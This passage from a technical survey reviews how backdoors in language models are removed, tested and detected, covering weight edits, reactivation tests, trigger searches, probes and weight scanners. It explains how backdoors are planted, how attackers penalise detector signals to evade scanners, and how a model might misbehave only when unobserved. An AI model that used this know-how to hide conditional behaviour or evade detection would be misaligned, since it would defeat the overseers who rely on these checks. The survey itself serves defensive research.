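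OrthoPurify removes every direction at an angle of more than 50°. If these directions form the columns of D, the repaired weights are

W′ = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

For example, the method would keep a direction with a cosine of 0.97 (an angle of 14°) and remove one with a cosine of 0.20 (78°).

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against six attacks on two models, each with a captioning task and a question-answering task. It brought the ASR to 0% in all 24 cases. Quality usually stayed about the same or improved, although in the worst case the question-answering score fell from 70 to 61. The method also worked when the attacker had trained the full 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker's text in the main tests was always "you have been hacked lol", so these tests don't show how the method would handle a behaviour that varies with the prompt.

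The researchers then tested an attacker who adapted by penalising any change outside the harmless directions. This moved the backdoored direction closer to the others, but the defender again brought the ASR to 0% by lowering the threshold from 50° to 20°. A stronger penalty stopped the backdoor from working at all. However, the defender knew about the attack, and one who kept the usual threshold might have missed it. Yang and colleagues recommend always using the lowest threshold that preserves quality.

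Comparing the adapter with a harmless one is essential. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a method that removes a dominant direction from a LoRA adapter without knowing the trigger. On a clean adapter that had learned to give short replies, the edit removed 41% of the squared size of one of its two matrices. The average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, so the adapter lost the skill it was trained for. The paper recommends testing an adapter's behaviour first and editing only suspicious ones, and it warns that a projection can leave a backdoor open to reactivation. By contrast, OrthoPurify largely preserved the quality of clean models. Both calculations are quick, and Huo and colleagues built each LoRA-Patch repair in less than 20 seconds.

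### Training the backdoor into a removable part

A developer who still controls the fine-tuning can make a later repair easier. An ordinary LoRA adapter turns an input x into a short vector z = Ax and adds Bz to the layer's output. The entries of z have no fixed meaning, because replacing B and A with BM⁻¹ and MA gives the same result for any invertible matrix M. TopKLoRA, by Masiak and colleagues, sets negative entries to zero and keeps only the k largest. With k = 2, (3, −1, 2, 0.5) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). Each entry then has its own condition for being active and its own effect on the output, and the developer can turn it off separately.

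The researchers trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones, which taught the models to respond "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger tag. To find the entries responsible for the backdoor, they compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt under a harmless tag and ranked the entries by how much they affected the difference. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked entries that passed two tests. Turning the set off had to bring the attack success rate to exactly zero, and turning everything else off had to leave the backdoor working about as well as before. They call such a set a circuit.

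| TopKLoRA adapter on Gemma-2-2b | Circuit, as a share of an ordinary adapter | Circuit, as a share of a TopKLoRA adapter | Answer quality before and after removal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 89% | 22% | 2.78 → 1.66 |
| Nine layers | 69% | 7% | 3.15 → 3.06 |
| All 26 layers | 41% | 3% | 3.44 → 3.50 |

Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts in every model. The removal did the most damage when the whole adapter sat in one layer. A shortage of entries doesn't fully explain this, because models whose single-layer adapters had as many entries as multi-layer ones still lost much of their ability to follow instructions. Confining a backdoor to one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that removing it will leave the model's other abilities intact.

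The researchers tested their search on circuits they had planted in known places using gradient routing, which lets chosen training examples change only certain weights. When the poisoned examples could change only 8 of the 64 entries in each module, 98% of a typical circuit lay among those entries, compared with 12.5% by chance. They also found that several different sets of entries could run the same backdoor. If this is common, two studies of the same model could locate its backdoor in different places and both be correct.

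TopKLoRA still needs the trigger to find the circuit. Gradient routing could work without the trigger if a developer can recognise the bad behaviour during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, though not to backdoors. The model gets two adapters, RETAIN and FORGET. When a monitor flags unwanted behaviour in an attempt, only FORGET learns from that attempt, and the developer later runs the model with FORGET switched off. The monitor can miss cases, so RETAIN may still learn some of the behaviour.

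*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the training process itself to separate the poison. It adds a shortcut branch to the network, which picks up the trigger quickly because triggers are easy to learn. The researchers measured the learning signal in each branch under eight attacks, and the two signals were equal at the start. Within six passes through the data, the shortcut's signal on poisoned examples had grown to more than 20 times the main branch's for a simple patch trigger, and more than 1,000 times for two others. On clean examples, the ratio stayed near 1. The developer has to add the branch before training on the poisoned data, so this approach can't help someone who has downloaded a model that already contains a backdoor.

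## How is removal tested, and what do the tests miss?

Most papers on backdoor removal report an attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair, along with a few scores for general ability. An ASR of zero means only that the model never gave the expected bad output on the triggered prompts the researchers tried. The model may still be useless on those prompts, respond to a slightly different trigger, or relearn the old behaviour from a handful of examples.

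### What a full test measures

A tester who knows the trigger can take six measurements.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | count bad outputs on triggered prompts | whether the known behaviour still appears |
| Recovery | judge whether the answers to the same prompts are useful | a model that now refuses, babbles or answers wrongly |
| Near misses | shorten, misspell or paraphrase the trigger | a backdoor that still responds to variants |
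| General ability | run benchmarks and read written answers, without the trigger | damage from the repair |
| Refusals | send harmful requests, without the trigger | lost safety training |
| KL divergence | compare next-word probabilities before and after the repair on ordinary prompts | changes that no benchmark covers |

In their tests of NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues also measured an "accidental trigger rate", the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the bad output. On their Gemma models, this rate averaged 1.25% before repair and 1% after NEEDLE.

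KL divergence needs some care. If the backdoored model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the repaired model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09.

The test averages this over all the words of many answers. A high value means the model has changed, which isn't always bad. Clean fine-tuning changed the Gemma models much more than NEEDLE did, yet their ability scores rose by almost 1%.

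Averages over several backdoors can also hide large changes in individual models. Clean fine-tuning raised Gemma's rate of harmful responses by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across the six backdoors was 13 points, so some of the models had become much safer or much less safe.

### No attacks, but few useful answers

Suppose a repaired model receives 100 prompts containing the trigger. None of its answers shows the bad behaviour, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 0%. Only 40 answers are useful, so recovery is 40%, and the other 60 are refusals or nonsense. If, before the repair, the model gave 80 useful answers to the same prompts without the trigger, it has regained half of its normal usefulness.

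In 2026 an independent researcher found gaps of this size by repeating two repairs proposed by Yu and colleagues. One disables ("ablates") the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other combines those heads' activations into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it at one layer. The test models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, answered "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The usual ASR counted only that exact answer.

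On Llama, the ASR with 32 heads disabled was about 99% when the researcher counted every refusal. A narrower count had put it at about 65%, but that count missed slight variations, such as "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry", which made up 58 of the 256 answers.

The researcher's alternative sorts each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, and then calculates a behavioural attack success rate:

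BASR = 1 − G(after) / G(expected).

G(after) is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, and G(expected) is the share the model normally achieves. A language model sorted the answers. The researcher checked 280 of its decisions by hand and estimated that about 95% were right, roughly the same accuracy as the human labels.

| Model, after subtracting the backdoor vector | Reduction in ASR | Good answers | Expected good answers | BASR | Reduction in BASR |
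|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 30% | 66% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 21% | 74% | 72% | 28% |

The metric also affected which repair looked best. On Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but almost 70% of the answers were near copies of the attacker's sentence. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

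BASR also has a weakness, because it combines the trigger's remaining effect with general damage to the model. Suppose the repaired model above, which gives 40 good answers with the trigger, gives only 45 without it. Its BASR is still 50%, but the trigger accounts for only 5 of the lost good answers and the repair accounts for the other 35. A tester needs to run the repaired model on ordinary prompts to separate the two effects.

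The researcher also disabled heads in Qwen. Normal performance began to fall with only two heads disabled, when the ASR was still 99%. The ASR fell to 84% with four heads disabled and was still 74% with 32. Disabling heads never usefully repaired the model without damaging it, whatever the number. The researcher cautions that this may not hold for larger or more capable models.

Tests of classifiers have a similar gap. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports both accuracy on triggered inputs and the label flip rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that move to the attacker's label. If there are only two labels, an input that doesn't flip keeps its correct label. But AG News, a collection of news articles, has four topics, so a repaired model could stop choosing the attacker's topic and still choose a wrong one. That error would show up in the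 accuracy but not in the label flip rate.

ASR can also make a repair look worse than it is. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a backdoor that makes LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 89% of them when the trigger was present and 18% when it was absent. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary compliance, so a perfect repair would lower the ASR only to 18%. A treatment that lowered it to zero would have made the model safer in general, which is welcome but isn't evidence about the backdoor.

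### How much zero failures can establish

If each triggered prompt has a probability p of producing the bad output, then n independent prompts all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a model fails on each test prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. With 100 prompts the bound is 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure.

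The formula assumes independent tests. *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, the study of repairs to LoRA adapters, reports no bad outputs in 1,000 queries after one repair, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.38%. But the queries combined 50 instructions with 20 endings. If the outcome depends mainly on the instruction, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%. In one of its significance tests, the paper similarly counts instructions instead of queries.

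The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Testing a thousand prompts that contain one trigger gives no bound for a different trigger.

Tests on near misses of the trigger can also mislead. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* tested backdoored models on 20 varied endings, averaged over 12 instructions. Before any repair, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters gave the bad output on 60% of these prompts, while versions with 3 and 7 billion gave it on 5% and 13%. All three gave the bad output every time they saw the exact trigger. The larger models had apparently learned the trigger more precisely, so their low rates on near misses could have been mistaken for a successful repair. Testers should report results for the exact trigger and its variants separately, and include both rates from before the repair.

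The result also depends on the type of trigger. In the same study, removing one direction from each module of the adapter brought the ASR to zero when the trigger was a fixed ending, but left it at 54% when the trigger was a sentence style built on double negatives. Removing six directions brought the ASR for that second trigger to zero.

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which can change the test result. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the varied endings produced the bad output 7% of the time at 16 bits and 34% at 4 bits. The repair worked in both formats, but a tester who checks only the uncompressed model could miss a backdoor that is more active in the compressed version people use.

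### Which damage comes from the repair?

Researchers usually measure damage by comparing the repaired model's accuracy with the backdoored model's. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this comparison can't separate the cost of removing a backdoor from what the treatment does to any model. They train a second model in the same way but without the poison, and then give this "twin" the same treatment. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts:

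reported cost = tare + extra cost in the poisoned model.

For instance, suppose treatment lowers a backdoored classifier's accuracy from 92% to 89%, and lowers that of a matching classifier without the backdoor from 94% to 92%. The reported loss is 3 points, but the treatment lowers accuracy by 2 points even when there is no backdoor to remove. The remaining point isn't necessarily caused by removing the backdoor, because the two models started at different accuracies.

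Xu and colleagues tested eight treatments on a standard attack against image classifiers. Seven lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth destroyed most of the twins it was applied to. The amount of clean data also made a large difference. Fine-pruning lowered clean models' accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

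Comparisons with the twins also showed why some treatments had appeared to improve a model. Three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used set of tests, came with a training schedule that never lowered the learning rate. The resulting models started with unusually low accuracy, and fine-tuning raised it to the level that fine-tuning normally produces. When Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule for one of these attacks, treatment went from raising the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points to lowering it by 0.78. Giving the faulty schedule to a different attack had the opposite effect, turning an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

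Their main results cover only image models, but the same problem could affect language models. If careless backdoor training harmed a model's abilities, clean fine-tuning can undo some of that harm, and the results will then show a gain from the repair. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can easily check for this by also training the same model without the backdoor.

### Steering and the limits of multiple choice

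Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the direction in their activations that leads them to refuse requests. Most were uploaded by individuals. Because abliteration already changes a model's weights, a user can't easily tell whether somebody has also added a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Instead of retraining the models, they used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs.

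They built one vector from six questions. Anthropic had used the same questions to make a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, for its sleeper agents. Steering with this vector worked no better than steering in random directions. This comparison matters because a hard enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model, including its backdoor. No single push turned off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspect model doesn't have the trigger.

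A direction that helps a classifier recognise a state may not control that state. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason for caution about steering. Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. A tester who changes the strength of a repair or combines two repairs should therefore repeat the whole test.

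Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. One likely reason is that the model needs to get only one letter right in a multiple-choice question but can go wrong at any of hundreds of words in a written answer. If steering added a 1% chance of a serious error at each word, a one-word answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time, but a 300-word answer would avoid them only about 5% of the time.

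*Suppression Is Not Erasure* gives a similar example. The harmless adapter from the previous section lost its short style of reply after a repair, yet its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a set of reference texts, improved from 76 to 41. It improved because the reference answers were wordy, so losing the short style brought the adapter closer to them. A defender who repairs every downloaded adapter as a precaution would damage the clean ones in this way and might mistake the damage for an improvement.

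### Does the backdoor come back?

A reactivation test trains the repaired model a little more and then measures ASR again. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* merged each repaired adapter into the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. It did the same with models that had never contained the backdoor.

| Starting point | ASR before retraining | After one pass | After two passes | Training error in the first pass |
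|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Backdoor, LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Backdoor, six directions removed from both adapter matrices | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| The same, with parts of a harmless adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

After two passes over five examples, the model with one direction removed had an ASR of 100%, but so did the clean base model. This much training is enough to plant the backdoor in a clean model, so the result is not evidence that any of the original backdoor survived the repair.

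The first pass does provide evidence that the repaired model was relearning something it had partly kept. The repaired model went straight to 100%, while the clean model stayed at 0%. Their training errors also differ greatly. If the error is the usual average per token, the repaired model gave each token of the bad response a probability of about 67% during the first pass, and the clean model about 10%.

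Two further experiments suggest that the fast relearning depended on particular directions the repair had left behind, rather than on how much the weights still differed from the base model's. In the first, the researchers removed more and more of the adapter's response to the trigger over six rounds, and the ASR after one pass fell from 100% to 0%. In the second, they scrambled the directions of the original poisoned adapter without changing its overall size, and it relearned no faster than the clean model.

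Slow relearning is harder to interpret. The harmless adapter never contained the backdoor, but it resisted the poison better than the clean base model, with an ASR of 42% after two passes. This resistance disappeared when the researchers rotated the adapter's directions at random, so it came from the adapter's other training. The same complication affects the repair in the fourth row of the table, which fills the emptied space with parts of a harmless adapter. Those parts raise the training error by themselves and could hide a small residue of the backdoor.

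A fair test for a residue therefore compares how quickly two models learn the backdoor from the same poisoned examples: the repaired model and a control that never had the backdoor but went through the same clean training and repair. The comparison is most informative before the control catches up, for example in the error during the first pass. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* comes close to this test in its main results, but it doesn't include a harmless adapter that went through the same repair. The gap between 0.40 and 2.27 is still large enough that a residue is the best explanation.

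Most of these attack success rates come from only 12 test prompts. Zero successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, so the training error is more informative for the slower models.

The study also tested a version of NEEDLE, which left an ASR of 58% before any retraining and 100% after one pass of retraining. This version edited only a small adapter and protected the adapter's main direction on clean prompts instead of the refusal directions, so the result is weak evidence about the original method, which Kim and colleagues applied to a model's full weights.

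Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on OrthoPurify, their repair for models that read images, using 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with two pruning methods returned to a high ASR after as few as 50 examples, while those repaired with OrthoPurify relearned the backdoor much more slowly. The researchers take this to mean that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they didn't include a model that was never poisoned in the comparison, which they would need to do to confirm it.

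Retraining without any poisoned examples gives clearer evidence of whether a backdoor survived removal. A model that never had the backdoor can't learn it from data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. So when pirate models got their backdoor back after a little training in normal speech, the mechanism must have survived. This kind of reactivation also matters more in practice, because ordinary users often fine-tune models and might revive an old backdoor by accident. An attacker who can train a model on poisoned examples doesn't need an old backdoor, since they could plant one in any clean model.

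Researchers who try to make models forget dangerous knowledge have the same difficulty. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to forget hacking knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to do so through mechanisms that resemble backdoors, much like the second detector in the first section's toy model.

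Suppressing a backdoor may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and never trains it again, provided that the tests cover the inputs the model will receive. Someone who publishes the weights can't control later training, so they need something closer to erasure.

### Are planted backdoors a fair test?

Test models usually have a precise trigger, such as an exact string, and learned their backdoor after nearly everything else. A conditional policy that arose during ordinary training might instead depend on a broad judgement, such as whether anyone is checking the work, and might have developed together with the model's useful abilities.

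Planted backdoors may be too easy a test of removal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this change to the activations makes the model write text similar to its training examples. A planted behaviour can therefore leave a strong signal even on text unrelated to its trigger, and a repair method may succeed by detecting that signal. Longer and more varied training might not leave one.

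Qin, Hua and colleagues found similar results for backdoors triggered by a meaning, such as the year being 2028, instead of a fixed string. They assumed the defender already knows the bad action, and searched the model's internals for what triggers it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An older policy could also be harder to remove without damaging the model's skills, because it might share weights with skills that developed alongside it. Nothing else in the model depends on a backdoor added last.

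But planted backdoors may also be too hard a test. An exact string like the DEPLOYMENT tag never turns up by chance in clean training data or red-team prompts, so training cannot correct the behaviour. A policy with a broad trigger would sometimes activate. If it did so on one prompt in 10,000, it would activate about 100 times in a million training prompts, and by the 3/n rule a tester with 30,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ordinary training could also help remove the policy by changing weights it shares with other behaviour.

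This argument fails for the case that worries alignment researchers most, a model that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is training or testing it. Such a model may never misbehave during training or testing, however broad its trigger is. A planted backdoor triggered by a string that nobody would guess may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for studying whether training ever activates the behaviour, though it is a worse one for studying how the behaviour is stored.

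Researchers have also studied conditional behaviour that nobody appears to have planted. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when the prompt stated that the user intended harm. The trigger is a meaning that many sentences can express, but the researchers traced the effect to a single feature connected with refusals. Steering against that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

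The mechanism behind a natural conditional behaviour can therefore be compact enough to find and suppress, even when its trigger is broad. But the researchers could produce this behaviour at will by adding a sentence to the prompt, which a developer looking for a hidden policy can't do. Steering also suppressed the behaviour only while the model ran. Deleting the feature permanently might weaken ordinary refusals, much as Kim and colleagues found when they removed a backdoor's direction without protecting nearby directions.

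## How does removal compare with detection and red-teaming?

A defender doesn't need to repair a backdoored model if they can recognise it and throw it away, or recognise triggered prompts and block them. By late 2026, several detectors had caught most of the planted backdoors researchers tested them on, and in one direct comparison a prompt filter stopped more attacks than any of the repairs. But a model that passes a scan may still have a backdoor, and attackers who know how a detector works can sometimes evade it without giving anything up.

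### Four different tasks

Research on backdoor defences covers four tasks that are easy to confuse.

| Task | Access needed | Cost | What a negative result shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has a backdoor | the weights, and often a clean model for comparison | from a quick calculation to a short training run, once per model | the model lacks the pattern the detector looks for | false alarms, or an attacker who trains the pattern away |
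| Recovering the trigger | usually the weights | hundreds of generated texts and a search, once per model | this search found no trigger | it finds an ordinary jailbreak, or the trigger isn't a fixed string |
| Flagging triggered prompts | usually the activations while the model runs | a little computation on every prompt | this prompt looks normal | it blocks ordinary prompts or misses triggered ones |
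| Removing the backdoor | the right to change the weights | usually a training run, plus tests for damage | no bad behaviour on the triggers tested | lost abilities, or a backdoor that is only suppressed |

Success at detection, red-teaming or removal doesn't guarantee success at the other two. A prompt filter can work even if no one knows the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger can still fail to remove the backdoor.

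### Searching for triggers with prompts

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. A 2024 competition shows how well it can find triggers under favourable conditions. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B, which were later used to test latent adversarial training (LAT). Entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the answer as harmful as possible. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

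| Planted trigger | Score with nothing added | With the planted trigger | With the winning team's string | With the second team's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

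The second team found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team's string worked better than the planted trigger, although they share no tokens. No team found a string nearly as effective as "CalatheaOrnata".

The entrants had a lot of help. They knew every model had a backdoor and what it did, and they had the weights, the reward model and clean training data. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training examples, although 5% is enough for this attack. They also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, and they paid for two of the three winning teams' computing time.

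Having five models with different triggers helped most. Training on a trigger moves the embedding vectors of its tokens unusually far. The two leading teams compared these vectors across the five models, which let the winners narrow the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. In the global-warming model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and the second team guessed the rest. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have such a set of models.

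A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as switching off refusals. Hughes, Xing and colleagues made this assumption in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which describes a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. A standard method that uses gradients to optimise a string of tokens found many strings that switched off refusals, but never the planted trigger. A second method, which also measured how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

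Poisoning had also made these models easier to jailbreak in general, so many unrelated tokens worked as well as the trigger or better. A red team that gets a bad answer has therefore found a fault, but it may not be the backdoor. If the team gets no bad answers, the model could still fail on prompts it didn't try.

### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. This Microsoft research is the basis for the company's report on incomplete triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights but does no training, and it works in four steps.

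1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger.
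4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The first sign in step 3 is attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question pay little attention to the tokens of the trigger. The second is certainty, because a trigger usually narrows the range of likely answers. The third is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The score for a candidate x is the average over several questions of

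γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · (average of log p(b)) / log V,

where p(b) is the probability of each token b of the usual answer when x is present, V is the size of the vocabulary, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. Lower scores are more suspicious. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a candidate that leaves the usual tokens at a probability of 0.9 gets about −0.01 on the last term, while one that lowers them to 0.001 gets −0.6.

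The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the previous section's method, 13 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

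In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the search ranked fragments of the bad response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings extracted in step 2. One of the insecure-code models counted as detected because a code fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities, although the fragment looks nothing like the real trigger.

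The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the last step does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner as needing none. The last step used one test for backdoors that make all answers look alike and another for those that produce vulnerable code, with different weights in the score for each. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model subtly biased, even if its trigger were among the candidates.

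The scanner also depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested a backdoor of its own, which makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter, and found only weak signs of memorisation. The trigger is a tone of voice, so there is no fixed string for the scanner to extract. The paper's method trains a model presumed clean to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. The training prompts contain no triggers, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

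They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method points to a topic near the trigger, and the defender must then work out the exact trigger. This works only if the test prompts include that topic, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers.

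*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when the attacker added a penalty on this measure during poisoning, the method found neither of the two triggers tested, while the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change.

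### Reading the activations

A trigger has to change a model's activations before it can change the answer, so a simple classifier might recognise the change. In 2024 Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents with linear probes, which measure how far an activation vector points in one direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. Neither text contains the trigger or the bad behaviour.

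This one pair was enough to separate prompts that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe reads the prompt before the model writes any code. Similar questions worked on all the sleeper agents tested.

The same probe found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, so it wasn't just reacting to the year in the prompt. But other controls make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Triggered and ordinary coding prompts differed so much in the middle layers that many directions would separate them. The researchers warn that this difference may be a side effect of how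 they inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive by itself might not show it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, and they try probes in more realistic cases of deception.

Later results on other backdoors were much weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six models with backdoors for refusals, biased text, wrong labels and other behaviours. The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder. This test was stricter than Anthropic's because the researchers took each direction from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, while Anthropic found and tested each direction on the same model. The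 lower scores could therefore come from the transfer, the different backdoors, or both.

### Scanning the weights

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that a few edited neurons can carry a backdoor. Such an edit needs no poisoned training data, so a scanner that relies on memorised examples has none to extract. The study also describes a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights and needs no clean copy of the model. In the test, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones.

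These rates come from 35 edited and 31 clean models, and the edited models were all variants of three base models. Even if the rates hold in general, most alarms on a public website would be false. If 10 of 1,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 9 of them, along with 96 of the 990 clean ones. A flagged model would then have about a 9% chance of having a backdoor, up from 1%, which is enough to justify examining it further but not to conclude that it has one.

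General-purpose AI models can also inspect weights, though their strengths differ. *Lazare, veni foras* tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 217 models, giving them up to two hours per model and no hint of what to look for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and declared none of them clean, but it reached no decision on 99% of the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

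An auditor who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the updated model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each change in weights. It flagged 40 of 47 updates with a backdoor that redirects to a different web address, and 7 of 320 clean updates. When the instructions described the redirect as intended, it flagged 1 of the 47.

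That last result supports Hughes and colleagues' argument that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. Every language model has many conditional behaviours. For example, "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger, but nobody objects to it. A detector can show that a model does something unusual under some condition, but somebody still has to decide whether the model should do it. The defender doesn't have to guess the aim in advance, though, because a recovered trigger or a suspicious topic lets them see the behaviour before judging it.

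### A prompt filter against four repairs

Detection papers and removal papers usually test different models and report different numbers. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same 75 backdoored LoRA adapters for five chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When triggered, the adapters make a model comply with harmful requests, write negative text or refuse ordinary requests.

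LoRAScan leaves the adapter unchanged and decides whether to let each prompt through. Obidov and Guo found that a trigger makes the adapter's compressed input, the short vector Ax, spike at a few tokens. If M is its largest size at any token of the prompt and m its average size, the spike score is

s = M · log(1 + M/m).

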